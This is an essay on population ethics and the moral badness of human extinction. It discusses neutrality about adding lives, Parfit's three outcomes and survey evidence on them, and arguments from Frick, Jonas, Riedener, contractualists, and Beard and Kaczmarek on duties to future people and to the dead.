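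But the principle also makes A better than C, so D must be better than C. Yet C and D each contain one person at 2, one at 3 and two at 4. They differ only in who has which level, so an impartial judge has to call them equally good.

Anyone who believes in neutrality and impartiality must therefore reject the principle, however harmless it looked. Greediness is then no longer a special problem, because it follows from treating additions as incommensurate and caring equally about everyone. Rabinowicz (2009) also argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that the intuition survives Broome's criticisms if interpreted correctly.

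This reply shows that Broome's demand is inconsistent with the rest of the view, but it does not make the consequences easier to accept. If I break the third person's leg and have a child, something bad still seems to have happened overall, and Frick needs to account for that.

Frick thinks that well-being gives us reasons in a similar way to promises. If you promise to meet a friend at noon, you have a reason to be there, but you have no reason to make promises just so that the world will contain more kept ones. The value of keeping a promise is conditional on having made it. Similarly, in his view, if a person exists or will exist, we have reason to want that person's life to go well, but this does not give us a reason to create people so that more lives go well.

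The comparison explains the asymmetry better than most attempts do. Creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise you know you will break, whereas declining to create a happy person is like making no promise. The comparison also helps explain the choice between A and C. Moving from A to C makes the third person worse off, and that person can object. The fourth person's happiness does not count in favor of the move, since nobody had a reason to create them. Moving from A to D also makes the third person worse off, but the second gains twice as much as the third loses. An agent can therefore have a reason to choose D over A and a reason not to choose C over A, even though C and D are equally good, because these reasons depend on what the agent owes to people who exist anyway.

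### What a defender of the total view can answer

On the total view, A is worth 10 and C and D are worth 13 each, so C and D are equally good, as impartiality requires, and both are better than A. Broome's principle also holds, because the total view counts adding a life as neutral only if that life is worth exactly zero, and combining such an addition with a bad change is always bad overall. Frick's example shows that three ideas conflict, and a defender of the total view can give up a different one, the neutrality of adding happy lives. They must then accept that C is better than A, although the third person is worse off in C and the fourth would have missed nothing by never existing.

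The comparison with promises can also be challenged. A promise creates something like a debt, and nobody thinks that a world without debts is missing anything. But a happy life includes friendships, jokes, good meals and work the person is glad to have done, and these look like good things in the world, not merely discharged obligations. Frick has to hold that they matter only because there is a person for whom they matter. The underlying disagreement is over whether people matter because they are containers for well-being, which would make the total view attractive, or well-being matters because people do, which would make Frick's position more natural.

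*Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics* describes Broome's proposal as a version of utilitarianism with a single positive level of well-being, c, whose exact location is vague. Adding a life above c makes things better, and adding one below it makes them worse. The value of an outcome is the sum of (w − c) over everyone in it, where w is each person's well-being. When c is well above zero, a huge population with lives barely worth living has negative value, which avoids the repugnant conclusion in its original form.

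However, this view implies that adding one dreadful life can be better than adding a hundred lives that are mildly worth living. If c is 2, adding a hundred people at level 1 makes things worse by 100, while adding one person at −50 makes them worse by only 52. For survival to be good on this view, later lives would have to exceed c on average. Later people could be glad to be alive and still fall short of that standard, and nobody can say precisely where c is.

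### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit thought that most people underestimate how bad extinction would be. According to the profile *Derek Parfit*, he made the point in the concluding section of the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, by comparing three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that some people survive, and a war that causes extinction. Peace is the best outcome and extinction the worst. He saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. As Schubert (2018) explains in *Psychology of existential risk*, his reason was that only extinction would take away the future.

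With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people and leave about 80 million. Killing the survivors as well would add about one per cent to the deaths. But 80 million people could rebuild. If they did, and ten billion people then lived in each century for a million years, a hundred trillion people would live who would never exist if the survivors were killed. On the total view, if those lives were good, the difference between the 99% war and extinction would be thousands of times larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war.

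Neutrality removes that calculation and seems to leave only the deaths to count. But on the greedy version, sparing the 80 million is good and also brings all their descendants into existence, and those neutral additions can absorb the good. We then can't say that the 99% war is a better outcome than the war that kills everyone, a conclusion almost nobody will accept. A follower of Frick can say that an agent ought to spare the survivors because they have a claim not to be killed. That gives the right advice, but it does not restore the ranking of outcomes.

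Parfit's judgement does not depend on the total view. A person can think the second difference is greater because extinction would end science, art and moral progress, or because humanity has final value. Their answer therefore shows how much they think would be lost with the future, but not what the loss would consist of.

### Whether people agree with Parfit

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people's views. They replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and peace with "no catastrophe", and they lowered the death toll of the smaller disaster from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater.

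The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the main experiment. The first was the control. In the second, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of people, and in the third it made people sterile but killed no one. The fourth included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fifth, the utopia version, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless it died out. The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans. They repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of extinction, as the most important cause.

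The table gives the share, among those with the expected ranking, who thought that the difference between near-extinction and extinction was the greater one.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
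| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people would say. If anything, the change from 99% to 80% makes the result more striking, because the step to extinction then accounts for a larger share of the deaths. In Parfit's version, 99 times as many people die in the first step as in the second, compared with only four times as many in the experiment.

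Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the victims and neglected the long-term consequences. The zebra and reminder results support this in both countries. The sterility result is less secure, because the difference from the plain version was clear in Britain but fell just short of statistical significance in America. The sterility version is also the closest to Glover's story, because nobody dies. Even in that version, most participants in both countries did not think that the step to extinction was the greater one, as the total view implies it is if the future is good.

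The utopia version produced a majority in every group, but this doesn't show that those people accept the total view. Unlike the plain version, its description of extinction included the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been responding to that loss rather than to the lost happiness. The reminder specified which consequences to think about, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

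An earlier survey in the same paper asked 183 Americans more directly about the total view's central claim, that the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer on a seven-point scale was 4.45, close to the midpoint of 4. Those who agreed more were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22). The correlation was stronger for expectations about the future (0.51), with people who expected a better future thinking extinction worse.

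In both large samples, participants who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were more likely to agree with Parfit. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards his view. It might, but people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways, and the moral question, unlike the test questions, has no known answer.

The original team ran the American and Oxford replications, and no independent group appears to have repeated the three-outcome comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a partly overlapping team (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later asked the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad at all. In the 2019 survey, 78% of Americans had said it would. The new surveys covered extinction within a century and allowed the answer "neither good nor bad". In these,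 69% of 185 Americans, 70% of 143 Chinese participants and 66% of a second American sample of 251 called extinction bad. Between 21% and 27% chose "neither", and fewer than one in ten thought it would be good.

Coleman and colleagues also asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. A trillion happy people on Kavka's second planet would not necessarily continue the progress humanity has made.

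## The argument from the value of humanity and of life itself

People who say that extinction would be bad because human progress would end are not asking for a larger number of happy people. They want something that already exists to continue. Johann Frick builds an alternative to the Argument from Additional Lives on this thought. He calls it the Argument from Final Value, and it runs roughly as follows:

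1. Humanity has final value because of its capacities, such as reasoning, using complex language, responding to moral reasons, making art and science, and remembering its own history.
2. Anyone who properly values a thing for its own sake has a pro tanto reason to help it last.
3. Humanity lasts only if new people replace those who die.

So we have a pro tanto reason to ensure that there are new people, and this reason doesn't depend on how much happiness they would add. Frick can therefore accept neutrality about adding happy lives and still object to extinction. He can also explain why Kavka's crowded planet, which empties after one generation, seems worse than the one whose population lasts.

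The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose a man says he loves the Welsh language for its own sake but doesn't care whether anyone will speak it in a hundred years. We would suspect that he only enjoys hearing it. Samuel Scheffler makes the general point that valuing something normally includes seeing reasons to preserve it, and most people think about species and cultures this way too. People who love Welsh want children to learn it because it will die out otherwise.

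### Cohen on cherishing and Lenman's objections

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished caring about the amount of value in the world from cherishing a particular valuable thing. Imagine that a museum could melt down a good bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly better one. Someone who wants as much value as possible should agree to this, but someone who cherishes the old statue will refuse, because the new one is not the statue they cherish. Cohen thought that the fact that a valuable thing already exists gives us a reason to keep it, which a small improvement doesn't outweigh, though he didn't claim that we should always keep it.

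James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) challenges the inference that if something is valuable, it is better for it to last longer. It may be good that there are white rhinos, but it doesn't follow that having more of them now would be better. It is good that there is jazz, but few people think history would have gone better if musicians had already been playing it in the sixteenth century. Humanity will end at some point anyway, and Lenman doubts that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, whether this happens sooner or later.

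Frick replies with his distinction between cherishing a thing and wanting more instances of it. This works well for the rhino example, since a conservationist may not care whether there are more rhinos than the species needs to survive.

The jazz example is harder to answer, because it concerns time rather than numbers. If an earlier start would not have made the history of jazz better, it is unclear why a later end would. Frick can say that cherishing is a response to something that exists. In 1550 there was no jazz to cherish, so nobody was failing to cherish it, whereas someone who let it die now would be giving up something they had. That seems right as an account of how people care about things. But Lenman's impersonal observer has no present moment to judge from, and would not obviously have to prefer the longer of two complete human histories, even if it were twice as long. Frick's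 reason looks strongest for people who already belong to humanity or know it well enough to cherish it.

Frick's argument also depends on what kind of thing humanity is. A symphony would not be better if it never stopped, and a person who loves it wants it to reach its end. If humanity were like a symphony, Glover's last generation could finish its projects, take the drug and count this as a good ending. Frick needs humanity to be more like a language, which has no natural end and which people can always go on using. That is plausible, since each generation starts work that it leaves to the next, but it could be less plausible if the last generation finished all its work.

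Frick also leaves open how strong the reason is and what sacrifices it can require. The value of Welsh is a reason to teach it in schools, and perhaps to pay for a television channel, but hardly a reason to stop young people from moving to places where nobody speaks it. Humanity is presumably worth more than any one language, but it is difficult to say how much more, because the argument gives no quantities to add up. On the total view, a future a thousand times longer is a thousand times better if the population and its happiness stay the same. Someone who cherishes humanity can prefer the longer future without thinking that it justifies a thousand times the sacrifice. They could also think that the reason is strong enough to justify funding asteroid telescopes but not making anybody have a child.

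### Jonas on technology and responsibility

Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher who left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York, reached a more demanding conclusion through a different argument. He argued that new technology had created a duty that earlier moral philosophers had never needed to consider.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which man sails the winter sea, traps birds and ploughs an untiring Earth year after year. For most of history people could assume that nature would recover from whatever they did to it, so ethics dealt with neighbours, friends and enemies, and left the distant future to chance or providence. But the effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add to one another and often cannot be undone. Jonas concludes that people now have a duty to find out what their actions will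 do. Because their power grows faster than their ability to predict its effects, they should also treat their ignorance as a reason for restraint.

This shows that humanity has become able to destroy itself, but not that doing so would be wrong. Jonas thought that Kant's ethics could not explain why it would be. Under Kant's test, an agent must be able to will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. The idea that humanity will one day end involves no contradiction, and neither does the idea that the living will secure their happiness in a way that prevents later people from existing. Everyone in Glover's story could consistently will that everyone take the drug. According to Jonas, a duty to keep the series of generations going therefore has to come from outside the series, and its basis "can only be metaphysical".

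Jonas nevertheless formulated the duty in four ways. Agents must act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". They must not destroy the future possibility of such life, or compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation on Earth. Most generally, they must include "the future wholeness of Man" among the objects of their will. These versions are not equivalent. A generation that watched an asteroid approach and did nothing would satisfy the two prohibitions, because it would not have destroyed anything, but it could hardly claim to have willed humanity's future. Jonas also says that there ought to be a habitable world with people in it "through all future time", which points to the stronger duty to prevent extinction from any cause.

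The word "genuine" in Jonas's imperative means that survival alone is not enough. Jonas worried about drugs and brain implants that would make people easier to manage, and about engineers redesigning the human species. A population of contented, remotely controlled people would not satisfy his imperative even if it lasted for a million years.

### From purposes in nature to a duty

Near the end of the 1972 paper, Jonas admits that he is stuck. The science that gave people their new powers also led them to see nature as free of value, which seems to leave no basis for the duty. In his 1979 book, published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he tries to solve this problem by finding purposes in nature.

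Theis (2019) explains in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung* that the argument starts with the purpose of a hammer. A hammer is for hammering, but this purpose belongs to the people who make and use it. A court of law also gets its purpose from people, but that purpose has to guide the judges and clerks who make up the court. When someone walks to a friend's house, the purpose belongs to the walker. A cat that stalks a mouse probably has no plan, but a feeling of hunger drives it, and its movements fit together as steps toward a meal. Jonas infers that purposes exist in nature as well as in human plans.

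Jonas finds the root of these purposes in metabolism. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, describes Jonas's view that an organism's continued existence is its own achievement. It constantly replaces its matter, and it dies if it stops. This is a better starting point than Mautner's claim that organisms behave as if they wanted to survive, because it distinguishes organisms from rivers, which do nothing to keep themselves flowing. But a candle flame also lasts only by taking in new wax and oxygen, and nobody thinks it has a purpose. Jonas has to show that a bacterium has something at stake that a flame doesn't, which is hard if the bacterium feels nothing.

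Once a thing has a purpose, other things can be good or bad for it. A soft head is bad for a hammer, and drought is bad for Taylor's oak. Theis quotes Jonas's conclusion that nature contains values because it contains purposes. These values are only relative to some purpose, and an instrument of torture can be good for its purpose too. Jonas therefore adds that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world with purposes is infinitely superior to one without any. Chernilo reports that Jonas calls this an axiom, meaning he doesn't derive it from biology.

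Jonas then needs to connect this goodness with somebody's duty. His example is a newborn baby, "whose mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". Whoever is there and able to help must care for the baby, even though it has made no bargain with anyone and can offer nothing in return. Jonas takes parents' care for their children as the model for all responsibility, because the child's need and the adult's power are enough to create the duty. Humanity now has power over everyone who will live later, and over the rest of nature, so it is responsible for them in a similar way. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* emphasizes that the duty covers both human beings and living nature.

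Jonas holds that the existence of beings who can be responsible is the first duty, rather than one among many, because it secures "the very premise of all obligation". Nobody can keep a promise, feed a baby or protect a forest in a world where nobody is capable of having duties. Chernilo quotes Jonas's claim that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide but mankind never does. For Jonas, Glover's drug would be impermissible even if everybody alive freely chose it, since later generations have not consented.

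But a world without responsible beings has no neglected duties, just as a world without promises has no broken ones. Jonas would reply that responsible beings are worth having for their own sake, not only because duties need someone to carry them out. He also says that nothing could have commanded the creation of humans, but that once humanity exists, it is committed to continuing. This is close to Frick's view that cherishing humanity gives people a reason to preserve it but would not have given anyone a reason to create it.

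### Whether Jonas derives an "ought" from an "is"

David Hume pointed out that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. Philosophers usually conclude from this that no set of purely factual statements entails a moral one. Jonas knew this objection but thought that a single counterexample was enough to refute it, and that the newborn was one.

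Jonas's example of the newborn isn't convincing. A man who described the baby's breathing perfectly and then denied that anyone should feed it would be monstrous, but he would not have contradicted himself. The rest of us see the duty at once because we already believe that babies matter. The example also has a limit that affects survival more directly, which is that the baby already exists and is hungry. A baby whom nobody conceives is never hungry, so its need cannot oblige anyone to conceive it. Theis quotes Jonas as saying that what doesn't exist has no claim to exist, and that a duty towards it may be impossible to justify without religion. The newborn example can support a duty to leave later people a decent planet if there are any, but not a duty to make sure that there are.

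The step from purposes to goodness has a similar gap. The malaria parasite maintains itself and multiplies as persistently as anything alive, but few people think this gives us a serious reason to preserve it. Jonas could say that it does give us a reason, but that child deaths from malaria outweigh it. He would still need to explain why the parasite's efforts count in its favour at all.

*Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (Farrell 2010) defends Jonas against Hume and argues that ethics needs an account of the good life that draws on biology. Jonas argues that the view of nature as valueless is itself metaphysical, and that modern societies accepted it because science worked so well, not because anyone had proved it. He may be right about this. But if nature does contain value, then "nature contains value" is already a value judgement, so Jonas starts from a value instead of deriving one from facts.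 He then avoids the logical objection but needs evidence for his starting point, and calling it an axiom provides none. Chernilo, who is sympathetic to much of Jonas's work, finds his direct appeal to nature "rather naive, indeed troubling".

Farrell also points out that Jonas models responsibility on parenthood but says little about sexual reproduction in his account of human nature. Metabolism keeps an individual alive only for a while, so an organism's struggle to preserve itself does not explain why its species should continue. Farrell thinks that an account of reproduction can fill this gap and that Jonas's contribution remains valuable.

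A simpler repair is to give up the derivation and start from an openly moral premise, that it is good for there to be beings who can recognize what others need and act on it. The argument could then use biology only to find out what such beings depend on, such as a stable climate, food and a long childhood with adults around. It would follow from the premise and these facts that we have a reason to preserve those beings and the conditions they need. However, someone who rejects the premise would no longer have to accept the conclusion. The argument would also closely resemble Frick's, with responsibility as the thing to cherish, and would leave the strength of the reason just as uncertain.

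### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

Jonas wondered whether any ethics could restrain such great powers without the idea of the sacred, but he thought religion had lost too much of its influence to help. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, asks what follows for someone who is still religious. He starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and concentrates on cases in which humanity destroys itself and leaves no intelligent successor.

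Aquinas believed that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations. Like everything else, they tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they have sex and bring up their young, and as rational beings they seek the truth about God. He held that individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to procreate. Riedener concludes that if humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in its God-given purpose as a species, in every respect and for ever. He thinks Christians can accept this without accepting Aquinas's views on contraception or homosexuality. He admits that not all Christians have agreed. Saint Paul seems to suggest that it would be best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought having children was evil.

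The manner of extinction matters too. If humanity died from its own nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, it would have overestimated its control over them and made a decision about life and death that, for Aquinas, belongs to God. This is pride, which he considered the gravest sin. Aquinas also held that only rational creatures are made in God's image. A utilitarian would say that a world of flourishing societies is better than a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, but only by degree, whereas Aquinas would see a difference in kind. For him, the loss of humanity would damage creation in a way that no number of contented lizards could make up for.

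These reasons avoid the is-ought problem that Jonas faces, at least for a believer. Aquinas can infer what people ought to do from their natural inclinations because he takes those inclinations as evidence of what God intends, and he already accepts that people ought to follow God's plan. Riedener suggests that a nonbeliever could keep the idea that humans have a role to fulfil and limits to respect. But without a God who assigned the role, it is again unclear why anyone must fulfil it.

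The most unusual part of Riedener's argument is that it treats avoiding self-destruction as a perfect negative duty, like the duty not to kill. A careless driver cannot make up for running someone over by giving to charity, and in the same way humanity cannot offset a reckless risk of extinction by helping the poor. It also doesn't matter that the victims of a risk may be centuries away. Riedener's conclusion doesn't use the usual calculation, which he sets out first. Ten billion people at a time, living a hundred years each for a billion years, make 10¹⁷ lives, so raising the probability of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a billion lives in expectation.

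Trust in God is no excuse, because believers still have to take precautions, such as checking their brakes. Good intentions are no excuse either. Aquinas allows people to cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, provided the good they aim at is proportionate to the harm and they cannot achieve it more safely. But Riedener compares humanity to someone who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time.

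This comparison also shows that the duty is less absolute than it sounds. To decide whether a risky technology violates it, people have to compare the good the technology would do with the harm it might cause. For example, medical research that would save millions of lives might carry a tiny risk of releasing a fatal virus, with no safer method available. The needs of the poor and the sick cannot outweigh the duty once it applies, but they help determine whether it applies.

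### What each argument asks for

| Argument | What it protects | More lives | Longer survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Lives | The total of happy lives | As many as possible | Only as a way to have more lives |
| Frick | Humanity as something to cherish | Enough for humanity to continue | Yes, but he doesn't say how strongly |
| Jonas | Genuine human life and responsibility, along with living nature | Enough for humanity to continue | Yes, indefinitely |
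| Riedener | Humanity's God-given purpose and special worth | Enough for the species to continue | Yes, but the duty not to destroy ourselves is stricter |

A world without death would separate these aims. Jonas notes that if people stopped dying, they would also have to stop having children, and nobody would then see the world for the first time. Humanity could last without new people, so Frick's third step would fail and his argument would give no reason to have any. Jonas suspects that people need the young, and the knowledge that their own time is limited, to avoid boredom and routine. Jonas's argument could therefore require new lives even if humanity could survive without them.

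The arguments also have different implications for government spending. Suppose a government can afford either an asteroid defence or better safety in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and each would reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount. Frick's argument gives it no reason to prefer one to the other, since humanity would be lost either way. Riedener thinks that letting an asteroid end humanity would be a serious moral failure, though perhaps less serious than destroying ourselves, so on his view the government should probably pay for laboratory safety first.

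## To whom the duty could be owed

Frick argues from the value of humanity and does not name anyone whom extinction would wrong. A man who burns the only copy of a great poem may act badly without wronging anyone, and letting humanity end might be bad in the same way. Sidney Hook, however, thought that a duty must be owed to somebody. Parfit called a similar idea the No Complainants Claim. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) defines it as the claim that an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone whom it wrongs. Anyone who accepts this and still objects to extinction has to identify someone whom extinction would wrong.

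### The non-identity problem

Future people seem the obvious candidates, but it is hard to say what they could complain of, even when it is certain that there will be people. Suppose a country can either farm its soil carefully or exhaust it. If it exhausts the soil, food will be cheap for a century and scarce afterwards. The choice also affects where people live, whom they marry and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. Three hundred years after the country chooses to exhaust its soil, probably nobody alive there would have existed if it had farmed carefully. Suppose their lives are hard but worth living. If one of them complains that her ancestors ruined the land, their defender can answer that careful farming would not have given her better harvests, because she would never have been born and other people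 would have had them.

Most people think it is wrong to exhaust the soil and leave later generations worse land. But the non-identity problem makes it difficult to say whom this wrongs. If the choice also affects who is born, the people who inherit the poor soil would not have existed otherwise.

In her Oxford thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids the problem. Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Finneron-Burns understands the people affected as standpoints, meaning positions that different people might occupy, such as that of a farmer who depends on exhausted land. Whoever farms the land in three hundred years will have a reason to reject a principle that let earlier people ruin it, even though careful farming would have led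 to different farmers.

This solution doesn't extend to extinction. The woman on the ruined land exists and can point to her hunger, even if it is hard to say how anyone could have made her better off. If her ancestors had taken Glover's drug, nobody would exist to have a complaint. Finneron-Burns says that existence can't be one of a standpoint's interests, because only people who exist can occupy a standpoint.

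### Finneron-Burns on the reasons against extinction

Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never get to live.
2. Civilization would disappear, along with all rational life.
3. People who are already alive would die or be in pain.
4. People would suffer psychologically in various ways.

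She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Scanlon does not allow anyone to reject a principle by appealing to impersonal values, so the loss of civilization does not count as a reason if it is only a loss to the universe. A historian could still object that extinction would make her work pointless, because that complaint is about her own life.

In her view, the first reason fails because wronging a person means failing to take that person's interests into account. If we follow a principle that lets us not create someone, nobody bears a burden as a result. She adds that a person must exist to have interests, so never existing can't be contrary to anyone's interests.

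A nuclear war that killed everyone would be wrong on both of the remaining grounds. The victims would die early, many in pain, and those who survived for a few weeks would see everything they loved destroyed. But the two grounds give an odd account of Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. The larger war adds the terrible loss of the last eighty million people, but it also removes the survivors' grief. The centuries that those survivors and their descendants might have had do not count on either ground.

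If everyone freely decided not to have children, Finneron-Burns's grounds would give little reason to object, because people who chose this could hardly reject a principle that let them choose it. The last of them would still grow old with nobody to nurse them or harvest food, and some could die early from neglect. They might therefore reject a principle that let a generation stop having children without preparing for its old age, perhaps by building machines to do the work. But many women could reasonably reject a principle that required them to bear children so that there would be nurses in eighty years, because that would also impose a heavy burden.

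Suppose instead that someone releases a gas that kills everyone painlessly in their sleep. Nobody notices, so nobody is traumatized, but everyone loses the rest of their life, and each victim could reject a principle that allowed this. In a harder case, a company knowingly releases a chemical that lowers fertility so gradually that every generation takes its small families for granted. Nobody dies early, and hardly anyone is upset until the very end. Even so, the company has, without asking, taken away people's ability to have children. A contractualist should count this as a complaint, although it isn't clearly a complaint about either pain and death or psychological trauma.

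Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, denies more broadly that there is any basic duty to perpetuate the species. He argues that, under contractualist and libertarian theories, beings who don't exist can neither take part in a social contract nor hold rights against the living. Utilitarians who accept the total view have a reason to create more happy people, but those who count only the people who will actually exist do not. For Narveson, survival is something people collectively want, and it depends on their freely choosing to have children. He concludes that a government has no moral basis for forcing anyone to reproduce, or for running a eugenic programme, to save the species.

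On its own, the point about contracts proves too much. Children born in 2100 can't take part in an agreement today either, so it would permit us to exhaust the soil. Scanlon's version avoids this result because it depends on what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they exist yet. Narveson's case is stronger when it rests on the distinction between treating future people badly and not creating them. Even then, denying a duty to create people doesn't justify ending humanity with an engineered virus, since the virus would kill people who have a right to live.

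### Whether possible people have a claim

Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek agree with much of what Finneron-Burns and Frick say in favour of survival, but they doubt that a contractualist has to ignore people who might never exist. Their argument comes from a posthumous paper by Parfit, who held that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them. We can't say that existing is better for a woman than never existing, because if she had never existed, she would not have fared in any way. But we can say that her life is good for her by looking only at the life itself.

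Parfit concluded that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Beard and Kaczmarek apply this to contractualism. They point out that Finneron-Burns counts only people's interest in avoiding burdens, although people also have an interest in receiving benefits. If a possible person would have a good life and be glad of it, we fail to consider her interests when we adopt a principle under which she never exists.

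They support this with the less disputed half of McMahan's asymmetry. A child's certain misery is a reason not to create her, yet if her parents act on that reason, she will never exist to benefit from it. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that a person's interest can count even if she doesn't exist in one of the outcomes. They grant that nobody has an interest in mere existence. Interests depend on the kind of life a person would lead, and nobody has an interest in having or avoiding a life at the neutral level.

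But the two cases differ, because if parents knowingly create a child who will only suffer, that child can complain, whereas nobody exists to complain if they decline to create a happy child. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the reason to create the happy child comes from the outcome in which she exists. But in that outcome her parents have already created her, so she can't complain that they failed to, and the same is true of anyone else who could claim to be owed existence.

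A defender can say that the claim rests on benevolence, which includes doing good to people as well as not harming them, and so was never a complaint. That seems right, and it would make creating a happy person kind. But the claim that not creating her wrongs her needs a further argument.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, appeal to gratitude. Many people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers who helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons after false alarms in the Cold War. Many of those people would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war, so they can't say the two men made them better off. Their gratitude makes sense if existence was nevertheless good for them. This is a good reason to believe existence can benefit someone, but it doesn't show that anyone has a claim to that benefit, because people can also be grateful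 for things nobody owed them.

Finneron-Burns also objects that if possible people had claims, almost every act would be wrong. A couple who stay up talking for an hour may conceive a different child than they otherwise would have, and any child they conceive replaces a vast number of other possible children, who would each have a claim too. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist need not weigh as much as an existing person's claim to be better off. On this view, a couple can remain childless because their own lives take priority.

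This avoids the absurd result, but it makes the claims of possible people much less useful as an argument against extinction. The people in Glover's story already exist and would be better off with the drug. If existing people's claims take strong priority, the possible people lose. If the priority is weak, the claims of possible people could again require couples to have children they don't want. Beard and Kaczmarek leave the degree of priority open. They also admit that their arguments could not force a contractualist to change sides, and that denying the claims of possible people is a legitimate position. They mainly show that contractualists have to argue for that denial rather than assume it.

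### Obligations to the dead

The duty could be owed to the dead, who, unlike possible people, have existed. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, they would wrong their forebears. Earlier people gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

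In Kaczmarek and Beard's central example, Jeff is very ill and needs a liver transplant. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people think Jeff has wronged Michael as well as harmed himself. Kaczmarek and Beard explain this by saying that when someone goes beyond duty and makes a great sacrifice so that another person can achieve some greater good, that person owes it to them to bring the good about. They call this the Unfinished Business Account. We have inherited vaccines, political freedoms and a world without a nuclear war from people who suffered to provide them, and these things could benefit many more generations.

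Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of being brought into existence.

The dispute is partly about trust. Kaczmarek and Beard had said that people who make sacrifices entrust their beneficiaries with making the most of those sacrifices. Finneron-Burns replies that trust requires a prior agreement, which nobody can make with the dead. She thinks that if a man gives his neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, they have not betrayed him. Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have betrayed him, but with adequate justification, because giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. They add that the neighbours should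 respond to the moral reasons that the gift creates and not simply to the giver's wishes. This matters because some of our ancestors made sacrifices for causes we now think were wicked, and nobody should have to complete those.

Finneron-Burns also asks how much benefit is enough. If a woman died in 1940 so that her children could live in freedom, and her children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren have done so, it seems strange to say that her sacrifice has not yet been rewarded. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile, and that no line separates worthwhile sacrifices from the rest. They accept that duties to the dead have limits, for example that nobody's sacrifice can oblige someone else to make a greater one.

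But Jeff's behaviour is shocking because he wastes the liver almost at once. If he had lived happily to ninety and then died without leaving anyone the means to live longer, Michael would have nothing to complain about. Glover's last generation resembles Jeff in this second case, because its members enjoy the peace and the vaccines to the end of their lives. The example supports a complaint against them only if they also had a duty to pass those benefits on to new people.

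Finneron-Burns's second objection is that the argument assumes new people would benefit from existing. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this, but deny that it begs the question. In their view, the complaint belongs to the dead, and the happiness of later people comes in only as part of what the dead made possible. So someone who thinks possible people have no claims can still accept that wasting the chance of their happiness wrongs the dead. This reply is clever, but it depends heavily on what the dead were trying to do. A doctor who risked her life to test a vaccine on herself probably wanted to protect whoever would otherwise catch the disease, and that aim isn't thwarted if no one is born to catch it.

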